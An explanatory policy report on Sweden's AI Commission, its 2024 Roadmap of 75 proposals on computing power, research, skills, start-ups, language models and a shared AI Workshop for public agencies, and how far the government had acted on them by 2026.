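# Sweden's AI Commission and its 2024 Roadmap for Sweden

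## Who sat on the AI Commission, what it was asked to do and what it concluded

The Swedish government appointed the AI Commission, a committee of inquiry, on 7 December 2023 to propose ways to strengthen the development and use of artificial intelligence (AI) in Sweden. The industrialist Carl-Henric Svanberg chaired it. On 26 November 2024 the commission presented its report, the Roadmap for Sweden, which contained 75 proposals at an estimated cost of about SEK 16.7 billion over ten years. In February 2026 the government adopted a national AI Strategy with an action plan as its main response.

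Swedish governments often prepare reforms through inquiries of this kind, which follow largely the same steps. The government writes terms of reference. The committee works independently of the ministries and submits a report, which is published in SOU, the numbered series of official inquiry reports. Agencies, municipalities, companies and associations then send in written comments during a consultation round (remiss). The government decides what to do next and is not obliged to follow the committee's proposals. It needs a bill and a vote in parliament to change a law. It can fund measures through the Budget Bill in the autumn or the smaller amending budget in the spring. It can usually give an agency a new task by government decision alone.

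### The terms of reference

Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson announced the commission on 23 August 2023. In *Will the Prime Minister be AI Swede of the Year?* (2023), the technology companies' trade association TechSverige welcomed his promise of no "mumbo jumbo" about Sweden leading the world in one thing or another. The government (Regeringen) issued the formal terms in December as dir. 2023:164, *Förstärkt AI-förmåga i Sverige* ("Strengthened AI capability in Sweden", 2023). The deadline was 1 July 2025.

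The government gave the commission five tasks:

- propose what higher education, research and digital infrastructure need if Sweden is to develop and use AI;
- propose how Sweden should act in the EU and elsewhere when others draw up rules for AI;
- propose how public bodies could use more AI;
- propose how Sweden could attract venture capital and make innovation easier;
- analyse how AI affects national security and democracy.

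It also asked for help finding a niche in which Sweden could become an important partner for other countries. The commission could describe problems in schools but not propose changes there. It had to suggest how to finance any proposal that would cost the state money.

The commission's international task started late. EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act, the union's main law on AI, just as the government presented the commission. Fredrik Sand of the association TechSverige observed in *Ketchup effect for AI?* (2023) that the most important decision in the area had just been made.

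### Members and experts

Svanberg was chairman of the truck maker AB Volvo and a former chief executive of Ericsson, the telecoms equipment company. The commission had ten other members. Sylvia Schwaag Serger and Fredrik Heintz were professors, and Heintz's field at Linköping University (2023) is AI and autonomous systems. Sara Mazur was executive member of the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation, which funds research. Nicklas Berild Lundblad was head of public policy at Google DeepMind, and Martin Svensson was managing director of AI Sweden, the national centre for applied AI. Ulrika Lindstrand had the title förbundsordförande, which Swedish union presidents use. The commission listed the other four by occupation only: the information security specialist Anne-Marie Eklund Löwinder, the head of digitalisation Olof Hernell, the IT director Marcus Matteby and the editor-in-chief Mathias Sundin.

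The commission itself chose seven high-level experts at its first meeting, on 26 January 2024. They brought in the heads of large companies and agencies. In its press release AI-kommissionen, as the commission is called in Swedish, gave their posts:

| Expert | Post |
|---|---|
| Katarina Areskoug | Former head of the European Commission's office in Sweden |
| Börje Ekholm | Chief executive, Ericsson |
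| Mats Granryd | Director general of GSMA, the mobile operators' association, and chairman of the power company Vattenfall |
| Martin Lundstedt | Chief executive, AB Volvo |
| Magnus Tyreman | Former head of McKinsey in Europe |
| Katrin Westling Palm | Director-general, Swedish Tax Agency |
| Nils Öberg | Director-general, Swedish Social Insurance Agency |

The last two posts matter because the commission went on to propose the Tax Agency and the Social Insurance Agency as suppliers of the AI Workshop, a shared service with which public bodies would build and test AI tools. The two agencies also calculated what the workshop would cost, according to SOU 2025:12, the version of the Roadmap in the official series (AI-kommissionen, 2025). The commission justified the choice by the agencies' experience and expertise. This is reasonable, and the high-level experts were advisers. Still, an agency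 that expects to run a service is not neutral about who should run it or what it should cost.

Other ties were looser. Mazur's foundation had paid for Berzelius, the AI supercomputer at Heintz's university. The commission also cited a research programme with Wallenberg money as a model for long-term funding. Sweden is small enough that it would be hard to fill such a commission with people who know the field but have no stake in it.

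Nobody appears to have objected publicly to the membership. TechSverige called it "perhaps a reasonable mix" of backgrounds. In AI Sweden's *Swedish Government establishes new AI commission* (2023), Svensson, himself a member, praised the broad representation. The Young Academy of Sweden, an organisation of younger researchers, later complained of too little academic expertise in the bodies the commission wanted to create, rather than in the commission itself.

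### An early report

The commission held five full-day meetings and 23 online ones. It also held over 200 meetings with more than 150 companies, agencies and other stakeholders, and said at the launch that these had involved 1,000 people. Susanne Ackum, dean of the business school at Linnaeus University, led a secretariat of five.

The commission reported seven months ahead of its deadline because, according to the Roadmap (AI Commission, 2024), important political decisions were urgent. It wanted the government to adopt an AI strategy in the spring of 2025 and provide the money in that spring's amending budget. Many of the proposals were new tasks or grants for agencies, which the government could have started on at once.

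The commission left some work undone because it reported early. Its November report lacked the impact assessment that Swedish rules require of an inquiry, so it wrote one afterwards, which it described as an overview, and published it with the Roadmap as SOU 2025:12 in February 2025. In the cost chapter, the commission urged the government to find room in the spring budget and argued that the investments would pay off, but it did not identify a source of financing. It also did not draft any statutes, and several proposals needed further inquiry before they could become law. In *The AI Commission should use the time and continue its work* (2024), the association TechSverige suggested that the commission spend its remaining six months on such questions. The commission instead declared its assignment complete in February.

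The consultation round then ran past the commission's own timetable. Göteborgs Stad (2025), the city of Gothenburg, received the report for comment on 4 March 2025, with replies due by 4 June, so the government could not both wait for the replies and decide everything that spring. Gothenburg's officials found that many proposals needed more investigation, and they wanted municipalities to help work out the strategy. Lunds universitet (Lund University) thought the report lacked a long-term perspective, for instance on how AI might erode people's skills, and that the commission had more or less equated AI with generative AI and large language models.

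### The diagnosis and the index behind it

The commission concluded that Sweden had good conditions for AI but was falling behind, mainly because it lacked political leadership. Swedish ministries are small, and agencies have wide freedom in their own fields. The commission thought this arrangement had served the country well but worked badly for a technology that affects every field, because each agency, region and municipality had to decide alone. People it met described many separate initiatives, little coordination and a fear of breaking the rules.

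The commission measured Sweden's lag in AI with the Global AI Index, published by the British news company Tortoise Media. Sweden fell from 17th place in 2023 to 25th of 83 countries in 2024, when it ranked tenth among EU members and 57th on government strategy. Tortoise combines indicators from seven areas and scales the scores so that the leading country gets 100 points. Some indicators measure absolute capacity, such as the number of AI companies or total investment in dollars, while others adjust for population or the size of the economy.

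| Area | Sweden's rank, 2024 | Examples of indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Government strategy | 57 | AI strategy, measurable targets, earmarked money, public investment |
| Development | 30 | Patents, contributions to open-source software |
| Infrastructure | 21 | Supercomputers, semiconductor trade, download speeds |
| Research | 19 | Publications, conference participation, research spending |
| Commercialisation | 18 | AI companies, start-ups, access to capital |
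| Talent | 15 | Graduates in technical subjects, AI specialists on LinkedIn |
| Operating environment | 5 | Public trust in AI, data protection, cybersecurity |

Sweden's eight-place fall may partly reflect a change in Tortoise's method between the two editions. Tortoise reduced the weight of the size-adjusted indicators, and this pushed small countries down. The commission acknowledged the change in an annex, but its summary of the Roadmap reports the fall without mentioning it. In its defence, the commission noted that Denmark fell only six places and Finland five. Sweden is the largest of the three, so the new method should have hurt it least.

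That argument is sound but limited, because it rests on two or three places in a part of the table where scores were close. Denmark in 22nd place, Sweden in 25th and Norway in 26th all had 16 points after rounding, so a country could drop several places on a difference of less than one point. The ranking supports the claim that Sweden was well behind the leaders, since the country in tenth place had 24 points, but it is much weaker evidence that Sweden had deteriorated faster than its neighbours.

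Sweden's 57th place on government strategy also needs careful interpretation, because many of the indicators record whether a country has a strategy, whether a head of government has signed it and whether there is a minister for AI. Sweden's decentralised administration also makes public spending on AI hard to add up, which lowers the score. Switzerland ranked 64th on government strategy but 12th overall, so a country can do well in AI despite a poor score in this area. The low rank was still relevant to the commission, which complained of weak central steering. But a government can raise this score considerably by publishing a strategy, and the commission itself expected an agreed strategy to satisfy many of the indicators. This limits how well the index measures progress, although the commission also chose it as its yardstick for 2030.

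The commission cited a calculation that Google commissioned from Implement Consulting Group, which found that full use of generative AI could raise Sweden's annual GDP by about 9 per cent within ten years, compared with 2 per cent if adoption came late. The commission did not estimate what its own proposals would yield, and conceded that they could not be matched exactly to the assumptions in such studies.

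### The 75 proposals

The proposals fall into twelve areas, of which skills, data and international positions hold almost half.

| Area | Proposals | With a sum of their own | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills | 13 | 7 | AI training for university teachers |
| Data | 12 | 1 | Easier data sharing between agencies |
| International positions | 11 | 4 | Co-financing of EU projects |
| Public sector | 7 | 3 | The AI Workshop |
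| Leadership and governance | 6 | 1 | A task force at the Prime Minister's Office |
| Innovation | 6 | 2 | Support for AI start-ups |
| Computing power | 5 | 3 | Co-financing of an EU computing centre for companies |
| Research | 5 | 5 | Centres of excellence |
| Energy | 4 | 0 | Talks with companies building data centres |
| Security | 4 | 2 | An institute for AI security |
| Telecoms | 1 | 0 | Analysis of EU competition rules |
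| Access to foreign AI | 1 | 0 | Keeping foreign platforms and tools available |

By this count, 28 proposals have a sum attached, although the summary row in the commission's list gives 24. Another 12 are inquiries, each with a standard amount of SEK 5 million a year. The commission expected the rest to cost nothing extra or to fit inside another proposal's budget. The number of proposals carried out therefore means little, since a set of three centres of excellence at SEK 300 million a year counts as one proposal, and so does a call to be more active in the EU.

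The commission also objected to picking and choosing among its proposals because half of them would not have half the effect. "It is the whole that delivers", it wrote. Its example was the AI Workshop. Public bodies cannot build shared AI tools there unless the law lets them share data. They also need computing power, clear rules on when they may use commercial cloud services, and staff who can recognise a use for AI. Someone in government has to push all of this through at the same time. If one part is missing, money spent on the others achieves less.

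The argument is convincing for that chain of proposals, but it is mostly assertion when applied to all 75. Courses in public libraries do not depend on technical attachés at embassies, and the commission wanted some measures to begin in 2025 while others went to further inquiry. The Wallenberg foundation also took a different view in its response (Knut och Alice Wallenbergs Stiftelse, 2025), urging caution with new initiatives and preferring to scale up what already worked. Mazur, a member of the commission, was one of the response's two signatories. It is probably more useful to check whether the government carried out the proposals that depend on each other, above all the AI Workshop and the changes to data law.

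### Energy and telecoms

The commission asked for no new money in these two areas, and much of what it proposed relied on work the government had already begun.

Swedish authorities expected electricity use to rise from 140 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year to between 200 and 340 by 2045. They made these scenarios before generative AI broke through, but allowed for data centres to use up to 21 TWh, almost ten times the estimated level at the time. The commission backed the government's existing plan to prepare for at least 300 TWh. It also wanted the government to watch AI's demand closely at the planned checkpoints from 2030, and the Swedish Energy Agency to report on that demand using better statistics from data centres. Its fourth proposal was that the government open talks with companies planning large data centres and seek agreements that safeguard Swedish interests. The commission worried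 that such centres could take scarce electricity while serving customers abroad, and argued that they would benefit society more if Swedish users got access to the computing power.

The commission noted that Sweden ranked 21st in GSMA's index of 5G networks, while Norway, Finland and Denmark were in the top seven. One common explanation, it wrote, is that operators earn too little to invest because the market is fragmented, partly as a result of EU competition rules. Its only proposal on telecoms was that an existing inquiry into the rollout of 5G and fibre should examine the ideas in Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, including looser rules on mergers. Operators make the same argument, and the heads of GSMA and Ericsson were among the commission's experts. The commission did ask the inquiry to weigh the costs against the benefits.

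In the consultation round, TechSverige supported the telecoms proposal but wanted more done to encourage the use of public networks. It opposed the proposal on data-centre statistics. The government later included both areas in its plans. *Sveriges AI-strategi*, its 2026 AI strategy, has a section on climate and energy, and the action plan, *Handlingsplan för Sveriges AI-strategi*, has headings for energy and digital infrastructure. It remains unconfirmed whether the Energy Agency got its reporting task, whether the data-centre talks took place, or whether the 5G inquiry took up the merger question. The plan for 300 TWh was government policy before the commission endorsed it, so it should not count as a result of the Roadmap.

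## Proposals on computing power, research, skills and start-ups, and what became of them

The commission requested SEK 16.7 billion over ten years, about 11 billion of it for these four areas, including 6.55 billion for research. The government has since funded some of the same things, usually on a smaller scale, and work on several of them had begun before the commission reported.

### Computing power

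Large AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel. A developer first trains a model by running large amounts of data through it, which can take months for a large language model. People then ask the finished model questions, a stage called inference.

The AI Commission budgeted separately for training AI models and for inference, which means running trained models, because the two need different kinds of computing capacity. Training jobs can wait in a queue, and at Berzelius, the Wallenberg-funded supercomputer in Linköping, they could wait several days. Inference needs spare capacity at all times, because many people may use a chatbot at once and each expects an answer within a fraction of a second. The commission proposed grants to the Swedish Research Council, a state research funder, of SEK 300 million for training and SEK 200 million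 for inference, each followed by SEK 25 million a year for upgrades. Companies and public bodies would share the inference capacity, and the commission expected inference to become the greater need.

The upgrade money looks inadequate. It would come to SEK 225 million per grant over the remaining nine years, which for training is less than the initial investment. That might keep a system running, but it would hardly pay for a replacement, and hardware in this field ages quickly.

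The commission judged the existing and planned machines insufficient. Berzelius ran at full load day and night and served basic research, with some access for companies through joint projects. Arrhenius, a new supercomputer also planned for Linköping, would replace the machines Swedish scientists used for conventional calculations. It would have a smaller proportion of GPUs, and physicists, chemists and climate researchers would need it first. Sweden was buying it with EuroHPC, the EU's joint body for supercomputers. The commission reported that the EU paid 35 per cent and Swedish funders SEK 510 million, whereas Computer Weekly described an equal split. The figures may differ because the commission included running costs.

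The commission thought the alternative, renting from cloud companies, suited users with uneven needs. But owning a machine is much cheaper per GPU hour if it is kept busy, and the law limits which data can go abroad. The commission also wanted the Research Council to report every year on whether capacity was sufficient, and preferred some oversupply because available capacity leads to new uses. This argument has some merit, but it makes it hard to judge when the state has bought enough capacity.

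As host of Arrhenius, a EuroHPC machine, Sweden could also apply for an AI Factory, an EU co-funded centre that gives companies and researchers computing power and help with AI. EuroHPC had reserved up to €20 million for Sweden over three years. NAISS, the national organisation for academic supercomputing, planned to apply for all of it, and the Swedish side had to contribute €30 million. The commission added running costs of €10 million a year for four years.

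| Item | EU | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | €10 million | €20 million |
| Training and support for users | €10 million | €10 million |
| Operation for four years | – | €40 million |
| Total | €20 million | €70 million |

At the exchange rate the commission used, Sweden's share was SEK 345 million at the start and SEK 115 million in each of the next four years, or SEK 805 million in all. Sweden would control the capacity it paid for, while users from across the EU could apply for the part that EuroHPC financed.

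The bid succeeded. On 10 December 2024, two weeks after the commission presented the Roadmap, the Swedish Research Council's *Sweden is establishing an AI factory with the support of EuroHPC JU* (2024) announced that EuroHPC had chosen Mimer, at Linköping University, as one of seven AI Factories. NAISS had submitted a preliminary expression of interest in June, so the commission did not bring Mimer about, but it could still influence whether the state paid. The government put money for Mimer in the Budget Bill for 2026, and according to the Government of Sweden's *Action plan for Sweden’s AI Strategy*, higher grants to the Research Council and the innovation agency Vinnova cover part of the Swedish co-financing. The commission had suggested the same two agencies. The plan does not specify the amount or who pays the rest.

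The supercomputer took longer. EuroHPC JU (2026) announced on 21 April 2026 that it had signed a contract with the supplier Bull. MSP Channel's *Bull announces AI infrastructure contract for Mimer AI Factory in Sweden* put the value at €30 million over five years, which matches the hardware budget in the original plan. NAISS expected to install the machine in Linköping later in 2026 (*Bull to deliver AI-optimised supercomputer for Mimer AI Factory*, 2026). Whether it was running by early December is unconfirmed.

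The action plan does not list the separate grants for training and inference. Erik Lindahl, the director of NAISS, expects small companies, public bodies and researchers to deploy AI on the Mimer machine, so it may handle some training and some inference. One purchase of about SEK 345 million would then replace three that would have cost about SEK 845 million. The government also funds NAISS's general work. In April 2026 it asked the Research Council to prepare to coordinate basic digital infrastructure for research nationally, as announced in Regeringskansliet's *Uppdrag till Vetenskapsrådet att förbereda ett nationellt samordningsansvar för grundläggande digital forskningsinfrastruktur* (2026). That assignment concerns organisation and is not the yearly capacity report that the commission proposed.

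The government has meanwhile joined a much larger EU project that the commission did not propose. On 30 July 2026 the European Commission invited tenders for up to seven AI gigafactories, which are very large computing centres, backed by up to €10 billion in European and national money. Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories* reported that 18 member states had signed a procurement agreement with EuroHPC. The participants are buying computing time for companies, researchers and public bodies, and countries can take part without hosting a centre. Estonia, for example, plans to spend up to €20 million, according to ERR News' *Estonia eyes €20 million share of EU's €10 billion AI computing drive*.

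On the same day, the Swedish government tasked the Tax Agency with making the gigafactories possible, partly to strengthen Sweden's independence, according to Regeringskansliet's *Sverige och EU tar första steg mot AI-gigafabriker* (2026). On 22 October the government authorised the agency to enter the July agreement, according to Regeringskansliet's *Nästa steg i satsningen på europeiska AI-gigafabriker* (2026). How much computing time Sweden will buy is unconfirmed. The choice of the Tax Agency is notable because the commission had wanted the Research Council and Vinnova to handle the AI Factory.

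### Research

Basic research turns into finished products unusually quickly in AI, and the AI Commission concluded that leading companies must do research themselves or work close to a university that does. It thought Sweden had a good research base but too few researchers. It wanted to recruit leading researchers from abroad and keep young ones, many of whom had to leave Sweden after their doctorates because of its migration rules.

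Much of that base was private. The Wallenberg AI, Autonomous Systems and Software Program (WASP) has a budget of SEK 6.5 billion until 2031. By late 2024 it had admitted more than 580 doctoral students, of whom over 140 had graduated, and recruited 67 researchers from other countries. The commission's research package cost almost exactly as much and had the same target of 600 new PhDs. But WASP trains specialists in AI and software, while the commission wanted graduate schools in which researchers from other fields, such as medicine or social science, learn to use AI in their own field.

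| Measure | SEK million per year | SEK million over ten years | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centres of excellence | 300 | 3,000 | – |
| Graduate schools for 600 PhD students | 240 | 2,400 | 4 million |
| 200 postdoc positions | 50 | 500 | 2.5 million |
| 500 posts combined with work outside academia | 35 | 350 | 0.7 million |
| 50 visiting professorships | 30 | 300 | 6 million |
| Total | 655 | 6,550 | |

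The Research Council would distribute all of this in open competition between universities. The combined posts would be cheap because the company or public body where the researcher works part-time would pay half. The Higher Education Act at the time allowed such posts only with healthcare providers, so they depended on a change to the act that the government had already proposed. The commission cited Canada as an example for the centres, because it has built its AI policy around three national institutes.

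The Wallenberg foundation preferred to scale up what already worked, though its own programme, WASP, was the most prominent example. The commission itself had warned that universities need the capacity to absorb new money. Its proposed three new centres, 600 doctoral students and 50 visiting professors would have drawn on the same limited group of supervisors as WASP.

The government presented its research and innovation bill in December 2024, weeks after the Roadmap. It announced clusters of excellence and graduate schools in AI, better digital infrastructure and new strategic research areas, one covering health, life science and AI. In November 2025 Erik Slottner, the minister for public administration, answered a question in parliament about what had happened to the 75 proposals. His reply, Finansdepartementet's *Svar på fråga 2025/26:219 av Rashid Farivar (SD)*, lists the bill first among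 its examples of proposals the government had taken forward.

That is hard to accept as it stands, because a research bill sets priorities for several years and ministries could not have drafted this one in the few weeks after 26 November. The commission may have had some influence before publication, since its expert group included people with titles common in the ministries, such as desk officer and deputy director, who had followed the work since April 2024. But the bill might well have looked much the same without the commission, so it is better evidence of agreement than of influence.

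The funding also differs from what the commission proposed. The government has told the Research Council to set up a programme of excellence clusters for breakthrough technology, including AI research institutes, with at least SEK 100 million a year for AI. By the commission's cost estimates, that would pay for one of the three centres. It is less than a sixth of the cost of the whole package, although the sum is a minimum and the strategic research areas may add to it. The action plan has no item for the postdocs, visiting professors or combined posts, and sets no target for the number of PhDs.

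The council also has a new task, to map needs and obstacles in the use of AI as a research tool across all subjects. The Roadmap described this use at length but made no separate proposal about it.

### Skills

Use of AI tools varied widely by age when the AI Commission wrote its report. The commission cited a Swedish Internet Foundation survey in which 30 per cent of the population had used an AI tool in 2023. The share was 60 per cent among people aged 18 to 34 and 5 per cent among those aged 65 to 84. The commission feared that such a gap would weaken public support for the technology and slow its spread.

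The commission also made an economic argument for public spending on training. Employers normally pay for training, but a trained employee can take a job elsewhere, so employers may train less than would be best for society. The commission acknowledged that the state might pay for courses companies would have bought anyway, but judged underinvestment to be the greater risk, without estimating either.

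| Proposal | Commission's price | Follow-up in the 2026 action plan |
|---|---|---|
| AI in adult education | SEK 100 million a year, 2025–2029 | SEK 2 million a year more for the Swedish Agency for the Media |
| AI in public libraries | SEK 100 million a year, 2025–2029 | None listed |
| Free AI tools for everyone | Further inquiry | None listed |
| AI training for university teachers | SEK 750 million, 2025–2027 | Universities must report on AI in their courses |
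| Courses for people in work | SEK 250 million, 2025–2027 | Short courses at seven institutions |
| AI Hub, a website with courses, forecasts and tools | SEK 10 million a year | None listed |
| Talks with unions and employers | No extra cost | Invitation planned |

The Roadmap would have given the money for adult education to folk high schools, study associations, the telecoms regulator PTS and the Swedish Agency for the Media. Only the Agency for the Media got a specific increase in the plan, for a campaign on disinformation and media literacy that the government had ordered before the Roadmap. PTS has a general assignment on digital inclusion, and the government intends to give it another with more emphasis on AI.

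The commission's most unusual proposal was that the state give all citizens free access to a selection of quality-tested AI services. It modelled this on the home-PC reform of 1998, which let employees borrow a computer from their employer without paying tax on the benefit. The comparison is loose, because the 1998 reform worked through employers and the tax system, whereas the state would have to negotiate with AI suppliers and probably pay them. The commission left a task force at the Prime Minister's Office to select the services, cap the cost and set the duration. The Roadmap's total excludes the proposal, although it could have been one of the largest items, since even SEK 100 per person a year would cost over SEK 1 billion in a country of more than ten million people.

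The commission also asked the government to consider free AI services for pupils and teachers, which came close to the limit of its mandate on schools. Lund University's concern that AI may erode people's skills applies especially to this proposal. The commission wanted evidence that AI improves learning before schools used it for teaching.

Judging by the action plan, the state has not taken up free access. It is unconfirmed whether private companies have made a similar offer. The need may also have changed, since many chatbots already have free basic versions. A state scheme would mainly help if it provided better tools than these or, as the library proposal would have done, someone to show people how to use them.

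There was more progress on higher education. In 2025 the Government of Sweden funded seven universities and colleges to develop short AI courses for professionals, and the Budget Bill for 2026 made that level of funding permanent. This corresponds well to the commission's proposal on courses for people in work, though the commission had asked for only three years of funding. The plan does not give the amount of funding.

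The larger sum was for lecturers, who the commission thought needed paid time to learn about AI and rewrite their courses. It wanted AI content in every degree programme, from law to biology. The government has instead required universities to report how they assess the need for AI in their courses and what they do to include it. These reports can show which universities are slow to act, but the requirement does not give lecturers more time for the work.

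The commission also wanted the Public Employment Service to publish twice-yearly forecasts of AI's effect on jobs, and wanted every unemployed person to take an AI course. The plan contains neither proposal, but it includes money for Statistics Sweden to survey more companies about their use of IT and to follow the industries where AI may change work most.

### Start-ups

The case for new state support was weaker here, as the AI Commission largely admitted. Private investment in AI was about 0.26 per cent of Swedish GDP in 2023, and only Israel had a higher share in the comparison the commission used. Sweden ranked seventh in AI start-ups per inhabitant. The weak point was the use of AI in ordinary companies. Around 10 per cent of firms with more than ten employees used it, against about 15 per cent in Denmark and Finland.

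The commission saw no general shortage of capital, but it identified two kinds of company that private investors tend to avoid. Some develop technology that is too risky and slow to pay off for a venture fund's schedule. Others cannot grow much because the problem they solve is too local, such as one specific to Swedish healthcare, even though the solution may be valuable to society. The commission proposed SEK 100 million a year for five years for both kinds, through Vinnova and Almi, the state-owned company that finances small businesses.

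This is a sensible description of where markets fail, but it is difficult to act on, because an official has to distinguish companies that investors rejected for their risk profile from those they rejected for a poor idea. The Roadmap also warns, based on research, that support for AI works better when it covers a whole sector than when it tries to pick winning companies. Grants to individual start-ups are hard to reconcile with that warning.

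The action plan does not include the extra SEK 100 million a year, and it does not mention Almi. The nearest measure is the government's instruction to Vinnova to spend at least SEK 570 million in 2026 within Advanced Digitalisation, a research and innovation programme that supports industrial uses of AI, other priority technologies and Swedish participation in European projects. The programme already existed, and according to Finansdepartementet the research bill of December 2024 expanded it. Start-ups may receive some of the money, but the programme has a different purpose, so the SEK 570 million is not directly comparable with the sum the commission asked for. The programme probably does more to address the commission's other concern, the slow uptake of AI in established industry.

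The commission also wanted Vinnova to investigate how the state could help pay for large projects whose benefits extend far beyond the participants. It sketched one such project, a national AI model trained on Swedish health data, which might cost SEK 5 billion over five years. It called this a vision and did not count it among the 75 proposals. The plan includes Vinnova funding for joint research clusters of companies and universities, but no inquiry into financing on that scale.

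### Swedish language models

Companies train large language models on text from the web, and only a small part of it is in Swedish. The AI Commission argued that commercial models were therefore worse in Swedish, and that their translations followed American habits of expression. It gave no test results. Commercial models have improved greatly since 2024, so this argument has probably weakened. The commission also had reasons that do not depend on quality. It argued that Sweden should not have to build critical services on models it does not control, and that developing a model gives the country expertise.

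Two groups had already built Swedish models. The National Library, which has collected everything printed in Sweden since 1661, had used its digitised material to train several smaller ones. AI Sweden, the state research institute RISE and a part of WASP had trained GPT-SW3 on Berzelius. GPT-SW3 has 40 billion parameters, the values a model learns in training, and was the first really large model for the Nordic languages. Both groups let anyone use their models for free.

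Copyright was the main obstacle. The library believes that an exception for text and data mining in research allows it to train models on its collections and release them. Several rights holders disagree and also object to how the developers made GPT-SW3. The commission wanted the government to appoint a national coordinator who would bring the parties together, lead the development of larger models that also handle images and sound, and work out a licensing system that pays authors and publishers. Researchers would have access at almost no cost.

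The government took a narrower approach, asking the National Library to analyse and prepare for wider use of the library's own models in the public sector, including the financial and copyright questions. The library delivered an interim report on 15 January 2026 and had until 1 June to deliver the final one. The government also increased the library's funding for storage and computing power, and gave the National Archives money to digitise more material for training AI.

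These grants give practical support to Swedish models, and the archive material could be useful to whoever trains the next one. However, the assignment concerns public bodies, while the commission also wanted small companies to have access so that large firms would not gain an unfair advantage. The library is also a party to the copyright dispute, so it is a poor substitute for a neutral coordinator. The action plan contains no system for paying rights holders. NAISS expects developers to use the Mimer machine for Swedish-controlled language models, but without a copyright agreement they may have the computing power before they have a settled right to use the texts.

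## Proposals on public agencies, data and security, and what became of them

Part of the National Library's new money pays for its work with the AI Workshop, the proposed shared service for public bodies. The AI Commission estimated that the workshop would cost SEK 2,145 million over five years, making it one of the most expensive proposals in the Roadmap. The commission expected the workshop's success to depend on other measures, including clear political leadership and new rules on data. The government has so far provided less than half that amount for the workshop and responded to some of the legal proposals with inquiries and guidance.

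### The AI Workshop

The AI Commission found that few public bodies in Sweden could afford a secure environment for developing AI, and that those that built AI services had no common place to share them. Its proposed workshop would offer computing power, standard tools and a catalogue of services, models and data that any agency, region or municipality could reuse. A task force of experts would visit bodies that had no AI staff. To give guidance through the workshop, the Agency for Digital Government (Digg) would receive SEK 4 million a year and the Authority for Privacy Protection (IMY), which supervises data protection, would receive SEK 8 million.

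The commission wanted the Tax Agency and the Social Insurance Agency, whose heads advised it, to run the workshop. Both had modern IT systems and already supplied other bodies. An earlier inquiry had independently proposed both as IT suppliers to central government.

The workshop would cost SEK 145 million in the first year and SEK 500 million in each of the next four. State grants, in some cases combined with loans, would pay for the start-up. Fees would later cover most of the cost, and each body's fee would depend on its size and how much it used the workshop.

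Digg and the consulting firm McKinsey estimated in 2020 that full use of AI could be worth SEK 140 billion a year to public administration, not counting the cost of introducing it. The workshop would pay for itself if it brought about half a per cent of that. Some of the commission's examples are weak. Sundsvall municipality tested fall sensors on 20 people in one nursing home, recorded 77 per cent fewer falls and calculated that the whole country could save SEK 8 billion a year. The National Courts Administration had better evidence for its translation service, which it estimated to be 90 per cent cheaper than a translation agency. Both bodies managed this without the workshop, so its value depends on how many others it helps to do the same.

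### How a small municipality would use it

Anyone in Sweden may ask to see a public body's documents. Before releasing a document, staff must remove any secret details. An AI masking service can find and black out names and other personal data. The National Courts Administration estimated that such a service could save it up to 220 person-years of work annually.

In the commission's example, the task force visits the municipality and works out which services would help. Support staff then help the municipality apply for access and connect securely, and it signs an electronic agreement after seeing the price. The workshop runs the service, so the municipality needs no powerful computers of its own.

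The legal questions are harder. Unmasked documents contain secret information, so the municipality discloses secrets when it sends them to another authority's system. Since 2023 the Public Access to Information and Secrecy Act has allowed this for purely technical processing or storage, unless it is inappropriate in the circumstances. The commission was unsure whether the exception covers cloud services that also analyse the material with AI. The municipality must also find a legal basis under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and settle who is responsible for the personal data. Slides in Naturvårdsverket's *Rätt till insyn* (2026) describe a separate masking project, involving a municipality, a university and private companies, that raised the same questions. They also list the practical risks that the tool may hide too much, which limits public access, or too little, which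 exposes secrets.

Since autumn 2022, IMY has run a regulatory sandbox in which it guides organisations through the data protection issues in a project. The commission wanted a separate track for public bodies, linked to the workshop, and a clear answer within a reasonable time for any body unsure whether an AI system broke the law. A municipality that received guidance would remain legally responsible, so the guidance would reduce its risk without removing it.

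In the Budget Bill for 2026, the government raised IMY's funding so that IMY could develop the sandbox and make it easier for public administration to use AI. This is close to the commission's proposal, although the government's action plan gives no sum. IMY also planned to focus on public bodies' use of AI in 2026, according to MLex's *Swedish privacy watchdog to focus on AI, child protection, law enforcement*. IMY may therefore later inspect a municipality it has advised, which could make some municipalities reluctant to ask for advice.

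The Social Insurance Agency (Försäkringskassan) and the Tax Agency (Skatteverket) have tried the masking example by giving Mörbylånga, a municipality on Öland, access to a service that the Social Insurance Agency had developed. They concluded in *Svar på regeringsuppdraget att utreda förutsättningarna för en AI-verkstad* (2026) that the workshop could create value early, but their summary gives no figures for time saved or errors made. The trial is better evidence that a municipality can connect to the service than that the service saves money.

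### Money, timetable and the problem with fees

The commission wanted the agencies to start building a workshop in 2025. The government instead asked them that summer to investigate the conditions for one, and they replied on 12 January 2026. By February, the government had assigned them to establish it. The Budget Bill for 2026 gave each agency SEK 100 million, with the same amount planned every year until 2030.

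| Year | Agencies' cost estimate, SEK million | Planned grants, SEK million | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 184 | 200 | +16 |
| 2027 | 262 | 200 | −62 |
| 2028 | 345 | 200 | −145 |
| 2029 | 347 | 200 | −147 |
| 2030 | 325 | 200 | −125 |
| Total | 1,463 | 1,000 | −463 |

The agencies' estimate is about a third lower than the commission's. The two may not be fully comparable, since the agencies' figure covers later years and spreads investments over time as depreciation. From 2027, the grants fall well short of even the lower estimate.

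The commission expected fees to fill such a gap, but Försäkringskassan and Skatteverket found legal problems with charging municipalities and regions. If the workshop charges them, the municipalities and regions probably have to put the service out to tender. If the service is entirely free, it may count as state aid under EU rules. Grant-funded services are easier to offer, but the commission wanted to move from grants to fees. State agencies do not face the procurement problem, but municipalities do, so the small municipalities that the commission most wanted to help are among the hardest to serve.

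The commission had also argued that the workshop would not restrict competition unlawfully, because it would meet a need that nobody else met. The agencies thought this argument probably held for services with high demands on security and public control. They advised against offering simpler services until the law was clearer. For those, the workshop would mainly help public bodies buy from private suppliers. The agencies asked for an assignment to draft new rules on competition, secrecy and personal data.

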